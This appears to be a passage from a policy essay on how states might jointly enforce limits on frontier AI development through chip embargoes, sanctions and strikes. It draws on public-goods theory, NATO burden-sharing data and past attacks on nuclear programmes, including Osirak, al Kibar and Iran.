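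Whether a chip embargo is weakest-link depends on how easily one supplier can replace another. South Korean and American memory makers compete, so both governments have to block sales. ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography, so the Dutch government could stop sales of new machines by itself. The United States has a similar power because chip companies around the world depend on American design software, which Washington can threaten to withdraw from firms that ignore its export rules. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe this power in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, but doubt how long it will work, since others are developing alternatives. When a competitor emerges in another country, a control that one state could operate alone also needs that country's agreement.

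Small leaks don't always ruin an embargo, either. Economists use the term *weaker-link* for cases where the smallest effort counts most but larger efforts still add something. A thousand smuggled chips do little for a defector that needs 100,000. But if the number needed falls as fast as Barnett's figures suggest, a leak that is harmless now could be enough for a dangerous training run within a few years, and the embargo will come closer to a pure weakest-link good. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) proves that, in weaker-link cases, suitable institutions can enforce themselves and leave partners better off than if each acted separately.

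### Adding up economic pressure

When the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the familiar free-riding problem arises. In the simplest version of Varian's model, the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest do none. Adding players does not change total effort, although the ideal total rises because more people benefit.

Sanctions differ from this because a country can cut off only its own trade. If the keenest government buys 10% of the defector's exports, it can cut them by at most 10%, however worried it is. The coalition has to recruit the defector's biggest customers, some of which may have little fear of AI. A country that stays out also weakens the others' sanctions if its firms buy what the others have stopped buying.

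Treaties have sometimes given states a reason to join efforts that depend on the sum of their contributions. Anomaly reports Barrett's comparison of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Once enough countries had signed the Montreal treaty, members imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply, and staying out became expensive as membership grew. Kyoto bound only 38 rich countries, so more than 150 others could free-ride. The coalition proposed for middle powers follows the Montreal pattern, with a minimum share of world GDP and trade restrictions on outsiders.

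But Anomaly thinks Barrett's comparison leaves out much of the explanation. Industry had fairly cheap substitutes for the chemicals that destroy ozone, while replacing fossil fuels costs far more. Frontier AI has no cheap substitute, so in this respect an AI limit looks more like the Kyoto Protocol.

### When one state does too much

Where action is cheap, a coalition may have the opposite problem to free-riding. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, gives the example of geoengineering that cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might cost about $8 billion a year, which one determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford. Countries would want different amounts of cooling, and those that want less couldn't easily reverse what another had done, so the country that wants the most would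 set the level for everyone. Weitzman calls this the *free-driver* problem.

Cyberattacks on data centres also cost little. A government that is more frightened than the rest, or has an old grievance against the defector, could strike while the others still expect negotiations to work. Other countries might then bear some of the consequences, as Qatar did when Iran retaliated for American bombing. The danger is greatest with acts that can't be undone, such as air strikes, whereas other countries can soften one state's sanctions by continuing to trade.

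Weitzman's remedy is a voting rule that makes it harder to raise the level of enforcement than to lower it. Suppose that five governments rate enforcement on a scale from 0, meaning no action, to 10, meaning air strikes, and that they favour levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. If each is free to act alone, the government that favours 10 imposes it on everyone. Suppose also that, for each government, a step above its preferred level is three times as bad as a step below it. The level that minimises the governments' total losses is then 1. Weitzman's rule would require three-quarters of the votes to raise the level and a quarter to lower it. At level 1, three of the five governments would vote to move to 2 and one would vote to move to 0. Neither side has enough votes, so the level stays at 1.

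Weitzman proves that the vote always produces the best level if the voting shares match the relative harm of doing too much and too little. The proof depends on every government weighing the two errors in the same ratio, which he admits is a very strong assumption. He calls the proposal almost surely naïve, because countries have rarely let an international vote bind them.

With AI, the ratio could be reversed. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone will think it far worse to miss a dangerous project than to stop a harmless one, so it should want a low voting threshold. In Weitzman's model, the 30% vote suggested for remote off-switches would be right if doing too little were slightly more than twice as bad as doing too much. That seems reasonable for chips that their owners can turn back on the next day. Bombing a data centre by mistake could start a war, so a strike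 should probably need far more votes. Even then, the rule would restrain only governments that feared the penalty for breaking it, and a superpower might not fear it.

### Free-riding under different kinds of agreement

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare ways of governing AI by asking who would free-ride, cheat or cut corners on safety under each. They expect professional norms to fail once a firm or state would gain more from a dangerous project than it would lose through disapproval. National rules are stronger, but a country that restricts only itself risks falling behind.

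Emery-Xu and colleagues regard a version of the nuclear non-proliferation system as the most feasible agreement between states. A few leading powers would keep advanced AI, agree on how to use it, stop it spreading and share some of its benefits with other states. Such a system can start without everyone's consent, and cheating does less harm, since the tenth country to get a powerful technology upsets the balance of power less than the first. The powerful members are the ones who may free-ride, by arming their friends, overlooking violations, or ceasing to provide the rewards and threats that keep others in line. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the nuclear system worked because the great powers made it a pillar of their foreign policy. They add that support fades as the danger seems to recede, as it did after the Cold War, when the strict Western export-control body CoCom gave way to the looser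 Wassenaar Arrangement.

This system also does not stop the leading powers from racing one another. A limit that binds them too is much closer to a weakest-link problem, because one large cheater could defeat it. Inspectors would have to detect a violation early enough for other states to stop it. Emery-Xu and colleagues searched arms-control treaties back to 1868 and found no clear case of major powers accepting such a limit on a powerful weapon that had no military substitute. States usually keep agreements partly because they expect to be punished later for cheating, but a single breach with advanced AI might make the cheater too strong to punish.

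Emery-Xu and colleagues' last option is an international monopoly, in which governments pool their resources in one organisation that stays far ahead of everyone else. If rivals see no hope of catching up, few will try, and the members will have less enforcing to do. Governments would invest jointly instead of looking for one state to volunteer, but the monopoly works only if its lead is very large. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up with a paused American industry, which suggests that nobody has such a lead today. Emery-Xu and colleagues also accept that a state might capture the organisation. They suggest putting its data centres where any major power could destroy them, but each power would then again be free to strike before the others thought it necessary.

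## Do small states leave the cost to large ones?

The economic pressure on a defector is the sum of what each country applies, and in the simplest model of such joint efforts, the state that most wants the result contributes everything. Military alliances offer the best test of whether governments behave this way. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) has figures for its members' military spending back to 1949, and Americans have complained about the imbalance for almost as long. According to the Cato Institute (2023), a Washington think tank, the United States has accounted for an average of about 36% of allied GDP since 1960 but more than 61% of allied military spending.

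The *exploitation hypothesis* is the claim that small members of an alliance leave a disproportionate share of the cost to large ones. If it is right, a coalition against dangerous AI projects should expect its smaller members to contribute little, even if they are worried about those projects.

### How a small ally can end up paying nothing

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats an alliance's security as a public good shared by its member states. Forces that defended West Germany and France against the Soviet Union also protected Belgium at almost no extra cost.

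Each government decides how much to spend on defence based on what its allies spend. Suppose a government would put 10 cents of any extra dollar of national income into defence. When an ally spends another dollar on its forces, the government gets a dollar's worth of defence free, which is like having an extra dollar of income. It wants only 10 cents of that to go to defence, so it cuts its own military budget by 90 cents and spends the money elsewhere. A country's *reaction curve* shows how much it would spend at each level of allied spending. In an alliance of two, spending settles where the curves cross, because neither government then wants to change its budget, given the other's. If one country wants far more defence than the other, the curves may never cross, and that country pays for everything.

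Olson and Zeckhauser's example has two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, and at first ignores the effect of income. Suppose a unit of defence costs either country 4. To Little Atlantis, one more unit is worth 10 when there is none, 9 when there is already one, and so on. To Big Atlantis, it is always worth twice as much. Alone, Little Atlantis would stop at 6 units and Big Atlantis at 8, because another unit would then be worth only what it costs. Once they ally, their combined 14 units are more than either wants, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total has fallen to 8. At that point another unit is worth only 2 to Little Atlantis, which keeps cutting until it contributes nothing, though it still gets a third of the benefit.

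The alliance also ends up with too little defence. Once it has 8 units, another unit would cost 4 and be worth 4 to one country and 2 to the other, or 6 in all. Neither country buys it, because each weighs the price against only its own gain.

Paying makes Big Atlantis poorer and saving makes Little Atlantis richer, which reduces the disproportion but doesn't eliminate it. If the two differ only in that Big Atlantis has twice the people, it would pay twice as much under a proportional split. But another unit of the shared good would still be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis as to Little Atlantis, at the same price, so either Big Atlantis would want to buy more or Little Atlantis would want to buy less.

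In this model, size matters only because a large country usually values security more in total. If two countries have equal incomes but one fears the enemy more, the more fearful one pays a share of the cost even larger than its share of the benefit. The case of unequal fear fits AI enforcement better, because a small government may be much more alarmed than a large one.

A large state gains little by bargaining hard with a small ally. Once it has signed a treaty, it can't easily threaten to leave the ally undefended, and carrying out the threat would let the enemy conquer that ally. It also has less to gain than the ally does, because a small ally that gives in adds only a little to the alliance's total defense.

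### NATO's budgets in 1964

The model predicts that larger allies will spend a larger share of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States had a gross national product (GNP) of $569 billion and spent 9.0% of it on defence, while Luxembourg had $0.5 billion and spent 1.7%. Britain spent 7.0%, West Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Denmark 3.3%. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 members by GNP and by the share they spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 means they match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. This was just significant at the usual 5% level.

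That correlation depends heavily on two countries. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7%, because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. The correlation rises to 0.73 without Portugal and falls to 0.36 without the United States, which is too weak to rule out chance with 13 countries. Much of the evidence about size therefore comes from the United States, which also had commitments in Asia that most of the other allies did not share.

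The comparison with NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots is more convincing. Members negotiated fixed percentages for these, so each paid only part of the cost of anything new, and smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their income than large ones did. Relative to national income, Norway's share in 1960 was seven times the American one, and the correlation between a member's income and the portion of it spent on shared facilities was −0.54. Smaller members had some private reasons to pay, since the facilities stood in continental Europe and the host countries ended up owning them. Still, governments that held back on their armies paid up under a fixed formula, which is encouraging for a coalition that needs to pay inspectors or compensate a member for lost trade. Olson and Zeckhauser thought it useless to lecture small allies about fair shares, since those allies were only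 following their interests, and recommended changing the cost-sharing rules instead.

### When an ally's help makes no difference

Olson and Zeckhauser allow for an exception in all-out war or extreme insecurity, when a government may spend all of any extra income on defence. Its allies' spending then gives it no reason to cut its own, and the large members stop bearing a disproportionate share of the cost. Between 1941 and 1944, American mobilisation gave Britain much more allied strength, yet the British war effort held steady or grew.

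Many people who want AI restraint believe that superintelligence could kill everyone or end their country's independence. A government that shared this belief might behave like wartime Britain and keep paying for enforcement even when others paid too. In that case, Barnett's expectation that frightened leaders would enforce a limit is more plausible than the ordinary model of alliances suggests.

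But German bombers had been hitting British cities since 1940, so the government had no doubt about the danger, whereas a forbidden training run may look harmless until it is too late. Britain's extra divisions were also useful however many the Americans sent. Sabotage and bombing are best-shot efforts, so even a terrified government can sensibly leave them to another state. The wartime exception therefore fits embargoes and broad sanctions better. Even in wartime, Olson and Zeckhauser expect allies to provide less than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores what its effort is worth to the others.

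### Benefits that a country keeps for itself

The soldiers Portugal raised to fight in Angola also added to NATO's strength. A government whose forces also serve its own purposes has a reason to pay for them regardless of what its allies do. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that a quarrelsome alliance may have larger forces than a harmonious one, since members that distrust one another are partly arming against each other.

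From the late 1970s, the economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors developed this into the *joint-product model*, in which the same military spending yields several kinds of benefit. Nuclear missiles that deter an attack protect all the allies at once. Troops and tanks defend a particular place, so a division in Norway can't also defend Turkey. Some benefits, such as holding a colony, go only to the country that pays. A country of any size will therefore spend more when it has to provide more of its own security.

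In 1967 NATO moved from threatening massive nuclear retaliation to "flexible response", in which conventional forces mattered more, so exploitation of large members by small ones would be expected to decline. According to *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2014), Sandler and John Forbes found that the correlation between size and defence effort fell from 0.32 in 1960 to 0.10 in 1975, and was no longer statistically significant after 1967. Olson and Zeckhauser had obtained 0.64 for 1960 with different data, so the measure is sensitive to the data used.

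Plümper and Neumayer also doubt that the type of weapon matters much. If better protection at home means that the United States would suffer less in a war over Denmark, Denmark benefits too, because the American promise to defend it becomes easier to believe. They think free-riding depends on how closely the allies' interests align. A small country can safely spend less on defence when it knows that its protector would have to defend it anyway.

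Preventing a loss of control over AI is a nearly pure public good, so it lies close to the nuclear end of Sandler's range. The means of enforcement are more mixed. A country that trains hackers, customs officers and intelligence analysts can also use them against ordinary spies and smugglers, so governments may train them for their own reasons. Few countries would get a similar side benefit from an air strike on a distant data centre.

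### Tests across more years and more alliances

The size of a country's military budget doesn't show whether the country is free-riding or just has smaller ambitions. The United States had troops in about 150 countries and most of the world's aircraft carriers, and would have outspent Denmark even without NATO. Plümper and Neumayer therefore studied year-to-year changes in spending by 12 smaller allies between 1956 and 1988.

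They estimated how much each ally's military budget grew for every extra percentage point of growth in the American budget, and did the same for the Soviet budget in years when it grew faster than the American one. An ally that fully matched either superpower would have a combined response of 1, and anything lower counts as free-riding. The estimates account for economic growth, involvement in wars and initial spending level.

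| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
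| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Only Portugal reached 1, though West Germany also did when Plümper and Neumayer left out the main years of the Vietnam War. The correlation between an ally's GDP and its degree of free-riding was 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the two largest economies after West Germany's free-rode most. Geography mattered more than size, since allies other than Portugal free-rode less if they bordered the Soviet bloc or lay within 150 miles of it by sea (a correlation of −0.72), although Turkey bordered the Soviet Union itself and free-rode heavily.

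The method ignores how much each ally spent at the start, as Plümper and Neumayer admit. An ally that spent very little in 1956 could pass by growing in step with the Americans, while one that started high and let its budget stagnate would fail. Britain and France were giving up empires in those years, so part of their low scores probably reflects shrinking commitments overseas. The finding that most smaller allies did not keep pace is fairly reliable, but the exact ranking of the countries is less so.

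NATO may also be a special case, because one member is so much larger than the rest. The political scientist Joshua Alley compared changes in military spending among members with large and small shares of their alliance's combined GDP, across 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, PoliSciData's summary of the 2021 study, reports little evidence that members with small shares free-ride. The Statecraft Lab (2021), the University of Virginia group where Alley worked, suggests this may be because alliance security is less of a public good than the theory assumes, or because members bargain over what each contributes.

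E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* finds little consensus in the wider literature on whether alliances change military spending at all. Some scholars think free-riding is more likely when the stronger partner is a democracy, because allies trust democracies to keep their promises.

A large ally can also want its smaller allies to spend little. Lanoszka (2015), in *Do Allies Really Free Ride?*, notes that West Germany, France and Italy began a joint nuclear weapons project in the late 1950s, and that the United States pressed its allies to give up such ambitions. An ally that depends on American missiles because the United States insisted on it is hardly exploiting the United States. *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, a book review in The National Interest, describes unequal shares as a deliberate American choice, since stronger allies are harder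 to influence. A superpower leading an AI coalition might likewise prefer members that contribute little and have little say in whom it strikes.

On this evidence, governments often rely on a dominant ally, but their size is a poor predictor of how much they do so, and their exposure to the threat is a better one.

### NATO since Crimea

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 raised the danger for some NATO members much more than for others. *Contributing to the global public good* (Krüger and Neugart, 2026) uses this as a natural experiment. It compares each member that borders Russia or Ukraine with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of less exposed members whose economies and military spending had followed a similar path before 2014. The mix serves as an estimate of what the border state would have spent without the annexation. By 2022 the border states were spending on average one percentage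 point of GDP more than their synthetic controls, according to *Turning point by increasing defense expenditures?*, TU Darmstadt's account of the study.

This confirms the prediction that countries which value the shared benefit more will pay more. If the annexation of Crimea also frightened the comparison countries into spending more, the true effect was even larger. The reaction-curve model also predicts that the other members would cut their spending as the border states armed. Krüger and Neugart compared these members with rich countries outside NATO and found no such cut. This is only mild evidence against the model, because most of the border states are small and their extra forces added little that the other members could rely on.

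Aid to Ukraine after the full-scale invasion of 2022 shows something similar. In *Burden-Sharing in Action*, Kuokštytė and Kuokstis used monthly and quarterly figures to test whether a government gives less when its neighbours and major allies give more, or gives more too. They stress the importance of following other countries, and conclude that a heightened threat can change the usual pattern of free-riding, at least in the short run.

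In 2014 NATO's leaders promised to spend 2% of GDP on defence. At The Hague in June 2025 they raised the target to 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for core military needs and 1.5% for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and networks. NATO (2026) puts the combined spending of the European allies and Canada at 1.4% of GDP in 2014 and 2.3% in 2025, after a rise of nearly 20% in 2025 alone. Tu.no's *Rapport* (2026), a Norwegian news report on the latest estimates, says this spending will rise a further 11% in 2026, to $634 billion, compared with $850 billion for the United States.

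The ranking by effort is now very different from that of 1964. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, lists Lithuania at 5.33% of GDP for 2026, Estonia at 5.11%, Latvia at 4.92% and Poland at 4.68%. The United States will spend a little over 3% and Slovenia 1.61%. Three of the alliance's smaller economies, all bordering Russia, carry the heaviest burdens relative to their income. Greece comes fifth at 3.65%, largely because of its long rivalry with Turkey, another ally, as Olson and Zeckhauser's remark about quarrelsome alliances would suggest.

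### Russia or Washington?

The increases have two obvious causes, fear of Russia and pressure from the United States. American pressure alone did little for decades. Every president from Eisenhower to Biden complained, according to the Cato Institute, but the American share of spending stayed far above its share of GDP. *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future* (Runje and Kotarski, 2026) cites 2024 research which found that presidential "shaming" of allies often backfires. Members near Russia and far from it have heard the same complaints since 2014, so pressure doesn't easily explain why the border states spend an extra point of GDP.

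But fear of Russia does not explain the timing of the latest jump. Russia had invaded Ukraine nearly three years before Trump returned to office in January 2025 and hinted that the United States might leave the alliance. The 20% rise and the 5% target both came that year, and Ahram Online's *NATO says defense spending rose 20 percent last year* (2026), an AFP report, attributes the target to pressure from Trump. ICDS also notes that about half of the 24 allies above 2% in 2025 had only just passed it, and a government spending out of fear would have no particular reason to stop there.

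The threat of attack and American pressure probably work together to raise allies' defence spending. Runje and Kotarski quote Trump as telling allies, "If you don't pay up, I'm not going to protect you". In Olson and Zeckhauser's terms, an ally that believes this expects less defence from the United States, but has to buy more of its own only if it fears an attack. Spain, which is far from Russia, has refused the 5% target. Threat seems to best explain which allies spend most, while American pressure explains why others raised their spending in 2025 and why many of them did no more than they had to.

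An AI coalition would find this kind of pressure hard to copy. The United States can refuse to defend Estonia, but it can't exclude Estonia from the benefit of stopping a dangerous AI project. A leading state would have to make a different threat, such as cutting off trade or access to its technology.

Fair shares would also be harder to set for AI limits than for defence. van Dam, a researcher at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, suggests dividing Europe's defence costs by GDP and closeness to Moscow, so that each country pays roughly according to what it gains. Distance is a useful proxy for fear because a government can't misreport how far its capital is from Moscow. There is no such measure for fear of superintelligence, so a government could lower its share by understating its fear.

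### From budgets to operations

Military budgets show which states could carry out a strike or a large cyberattack, and how governments adjust over many years to their enemies and allies. They are a much weaker guide to which states would act, because a defence budget mostly pays for soldiers and equipment that the country keeps, and much of the money goes to its own workers and factories. A state that bombs a data centre or cuts off a big customer is left with nothing similar.

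Countries that spend more on defence are not always more willing to join military operations. Lanoszka observes that the quarrels over Afghanistan were more about who would send forces to the most dangerous areas than about budgets. According to Runje and Kotarski, some researchers therefore prefer to measure commitment by the number of troops a country sends abroad relative to its population. *Is European NATO Really Free-riding?* adds surveys that asked citizens whether they would fight for their country. Few said yes in much of European NATO after the Cold War, particularly in states that host American bases. Part of the reason may be that the danger had receded, but a coalition might still find that the countries it protects best are the least willing to accept casualties.

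NATO's accounting also leaves out much of what enforcement would cost. The definition covers soldiers' pensions and military research but excludes civil defence and payments for war damage. It also does not count exports that a country gives up under sanctions. If the Netherlands stopped selling chip-making machines to a defector, and the defector responded with a missile strike on Rotterdam, neither loss would raise NATO's figure for Dutch defence spending.

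Even these simple figures needed correcting. In March 2026 NATO reported that every ally had reached 2% of GDP in the previous year. By July, once figures for actual spending had replaced the governments' plans, ICDS found Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below 2%. An AI coalition would have to check vaguer promises, such as members' commitments to inspect their chip exporters thoroughly. It would also have much less time, because a defector might finish a training run in months, while NATO's members have until 2035 to reach 5%.

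## Which states have most reason to pay to stop an AI project?

Past attacks on nuclear programmes are a better guide than defence budgets to which governments would strike a defector's data centre, because in each attack a state took a risk that may have made others safer too. The state that acts might be the largest, since it has the most to protect, or the one most exposed to the danger. Or it might be one that would gain something the others wouldn't, such as a weakened rival.

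### One leader or a small group?

In 1973 the economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the best-known argument that large states have most reason to pay. He thought the Great Depression went so deep because no country kept its markets open and lent freely during the crisis. Britain no longer could, and the United States was unwilling. He concluded that the world economy needs one country to stabilise it. Economic stability is a public good, so states supply too little of it unless one of them gains enough to pay for it alone. A single state paying in this way is called *hegemonic provision*, after hegemon, a state that dominates the others. In the earlier example, five governments each gain 10 from an operation that costs 30, and none acts. If one of them gained 35, it would pay the 30 itself and the other four would be protected for free.

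Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, calls this only a special case of cooperation. The theory assumes that states can't act together, but a small group may well be able to. Suppose each of the five states gains 11 instead of 10. Three of them can pay 10 each and have a net gain of 1 each. None of the three can free-ride on the other two, who would have to pay 15 each for a gain of 11 and would give up. The two states outside the group still pay nothing.

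In Snidal's models, a hegemon's decline can also leave everyone better off. A lone leader buys only as much of the shared good as its own benefit justifies, as Big Atlantis did, whereas states that bargain as a group also consider each other's gains.

But somebody still has to decide which three of the five will contribute, and each would prefer to be one of the two that don't. The three must also notice quickly when one of them stops contributing, which is easy enough with warships and much harder with secret sabotage.

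### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written before the strikes on Iran, the political scientist Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks by states since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars already under way. Allied forces attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft hit Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are closer to what enforcing an AI limit would involve, because a government chose to start hostilities.

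In 1977 Israel asked Iran to join it in striking Iraq, but Iran wasn't interested until Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Iranian jets bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor days later but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use and international inspectors were monitoring it, so many governments did not accept that it was a threat. The United States joined a unanimous Security Council vote condemning the raid and held up a delivery of fighter jets to Israel. Any government that was privately relieved could therefore benefit from the raid and still punish Israel for it. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate at the time.

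The Syrian case is the clearest evidence against size as a predictor of which state will act. Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help, and Israel's Prime Minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the mission would have been easy for the Air Force, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback". Israel bombed the site itself in September 2007. Syria bulldozed what was left and did not retaliate, and few leaders complained.

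Other governments that wanted to strike nuclear sites also sought partners, usually without success. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear plant, but the United States did not join. South Africa went on to build six bombs. In the 1980s India sought a joint raid with Israel on Pakistan's enrichment plant, and Indira Gandhi approved a strike before calling it off at the last minute. Libya wanted to avenge the strike on Osirak by attacking Israel's reactor at Dimona, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping.

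### Which programmes drew attacks

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) tested these patterns in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, using every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely when a government feared that the other state would use the bomb or become more aggressive. According to the published version (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and opposed foreign policy interests each raise this fear.

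All three concern the relationship between attacker and target, not the attacker's size. Size matters mainly as a minimum requirement. Fuhrmann's example is Zambia, which might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could not have done much about it alone. Algeria may have wanted a bomb, but Israel did not attack its nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

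In the 2009 version, the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. This seems to conflict with Bush's reasoning in 2007, and with India's, since officials in New Delhi also feared condemnation. The most likely explanation is that these risks matter most to governments that are only moderately frightened. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States, and Israel attacked despite facing the same risks. The statistics deserve some caution, though, because there were few attacks and the data mix them with attacks that governments only considered, so a few old enmities strongly affect the results.

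Fuhrmann and Kreps later applied their findings to Iran on the political science site Good Authority. They judged an attack less likely than press coverage implied, because such attacks usually require a history of violence between the two states. Iran first attacked Israel directly from its own territory in April 2024, and Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites fourteen months later.

### Who paid for the strikes on Iran?

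In June 2025 Israel, the state more exposed to Iran's nuclear program, began the attack on it, and the United States, the strongest state, joined in. Israel had no bombs that could reach the enrichment plant Iran had built under a mountain at Fordow. The United States had such bombs and dropped them on the plant. Iran retaliated mostly against Israel, though it also fired missiles at the American base in Qatar.

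The United States and Israel carried out the second attack, on 28 February 2026, jointly from the first day. *US, Israel launch ‘major combat operations’ in Iran* (Gambrell, Toropin and colleagues, 2026) reported that President Trump said of possible American casualties that this "often happens in war". The strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit nuclear and military sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*. The United States wanted a change of regime as well as to prevent a bomb, so the war is a poor test of whether states will take on burdens just to uphold a limit. It does suggest that a distant great power commits more when it has several aims.

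Those wider aims probably made help harder to find. Trump was furious that NATO would not intervene when Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a quarter of the world's oil and gas. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said Europe was slow to respond because Trump had not told allies in advance, to preserve surprise, and added that allies were now supplying bases and logistics (Noury 2026, *Trump again chides NATO for failing to back US operations in Iran*). In July Washington was still urging Britain and France to lead a naval patrol of the strait, but the allies wanted a ceasefire first (McLeary and Webber 2026, *Allies shrug as US pushes for Strait of Hormuz patrol*).

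European governments had a good deal to gain from an open strait, so their refusal to help was partly free-riding, but they also did not want to deal with the consequences of a war they had not chosen. An AI coalition would face the same difficulty, because a state planning sabotage or bombing wants surprise, which conflicts with its allies' wish to be consulted.

The Gulf states had tried to calm the crisis, but they suffered much of Iran's retaliation. By 18 March Iran had fired 342 missiles and 1,699 drones at the United Arab Emirates, and 203 missiles and 87 drones at Qatar. After two weeks of attacks, Gulf governments were urging Washington not to stop until Iran's forces were much weaker. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain eventually attacked Iran themselves. When American aircraft struck Iran again in June, Iran retaliated against Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to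 Associated Press' *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026).

The Brussels Times' *US-Iran war has caused over $200 billion in damage in the Gulf* (2026) reports that the insurer Allianz Trade puts the physical damage in the Gulf at just over $200 billion and the total cost to Gulf economies at $790 billion by 2030. The US Defense Department estimated its military spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November. These figures measure different things, and the American one leaves out higher fuel prices at home, but the Gulf bystanders probably lost more than the United States, which led the attack. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026) reports that the war is also drawing down reserves that Gulf governments had set aside for the end of the oil age.

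| Attack | Who struck | Who helped | Who stood aside | Who bore the retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | No one openly | The United States, which then condemned the raid | Nobody at the time |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israel | No one in the strike itself | The United States, which Israel had asked to do it | Nobody |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | The United States, with missile defence before it joined | Britain, France and Germany | Mostly Israel, plus a base in Qatar |
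| Iran, from February 2026 | The United States and Israel | European allies, with bases and logistics | The same allies, in the Strait of Hormuz | Israel, the Gulf states, Jordan, American bases and merchant ships |

Israel struck in all four cases, so exposure looks like the best predictor of who acts, though one country's history is weak evidence for a general rule. More expensive operations also depended more on the largest power. None of the three predictors is much use for predicting who bears the retaliation, because that depended on which countries were within reach and hosted American forces.

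Bearing the burden did not guarantee success either. By June 2026 the war had failed to dismantle Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities and had badly shaken Gulf confidence in American protection, according to sources cited in *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026). In November, *US avoids all-out war, but why is the Gulf paying the price* (Stephen, 2026) described Gulf countries as still under attack while Washington avoided a full-scale war.

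### The United States and China

A nuclear weapon mostly threatens its owner's enemies, so some state usually has a strong reason to stop it. With AI, only the fear of being overtaken gives particular countries such a reason, chiefly the United States and China. They are also the two largest powers, and each would gain privately from stopping the other because its own companies would then lead. Threat, size and private gain all predict that these two countries should be the most willing to pay.

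But the United States and China are each other's most likely target. In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and the options included using Taiwanese saboteurs. American officials chose not to attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Fuhrmann attributes the decision partly to the military cost, even though China was far weaker then than it is now. No state has yet carried out a peacetime strike on the nuclear sites of a state that could do comparable damage in return. Washington and Beijing are therefore more likely to use covert sabotage against each other, or export controls in the American case, than open force.

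Private gain also makes other countries suspicious. An American cyberattack on a Chinese training run would look the same to Indonesia whether the motive was human survival or American market share. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so many countries would doubt claims that it must be stopped. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so outsiders would struggle to check an accusation. Iraq's Osirak reactor was a civilian plant under inspection, and Israel, though certain of Iraq's intentions, persuaded few others. A superpower can reduce suspicion by halting its own frontier training first, since it would then have a much smaller lead to protect.

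Against a third country, the two superpowers could be the kind of small group Snidal has in mind. Both would rather not have a new rival, and a joint accusation would be more believable than one from either alone. The nuclear record suggests that they would not treat all third countries alike. Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear plants in the early 1950s. Washington might be similarly tolerant of a forbidden training run in a friendly democracy, although losing control of an AI there would be just as dangerous. China would then have the stronger reason to act, but the democracy might have an American promise of protection.

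### The countries that make the chips

An embargo can hardly work unless the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all take part. Japan matters because it supplies chipmaking chemicals, wafers and production equipment. These four states therefore have little to gain from free-riding, but a government may still refuse to join if it would lose more than it gains.

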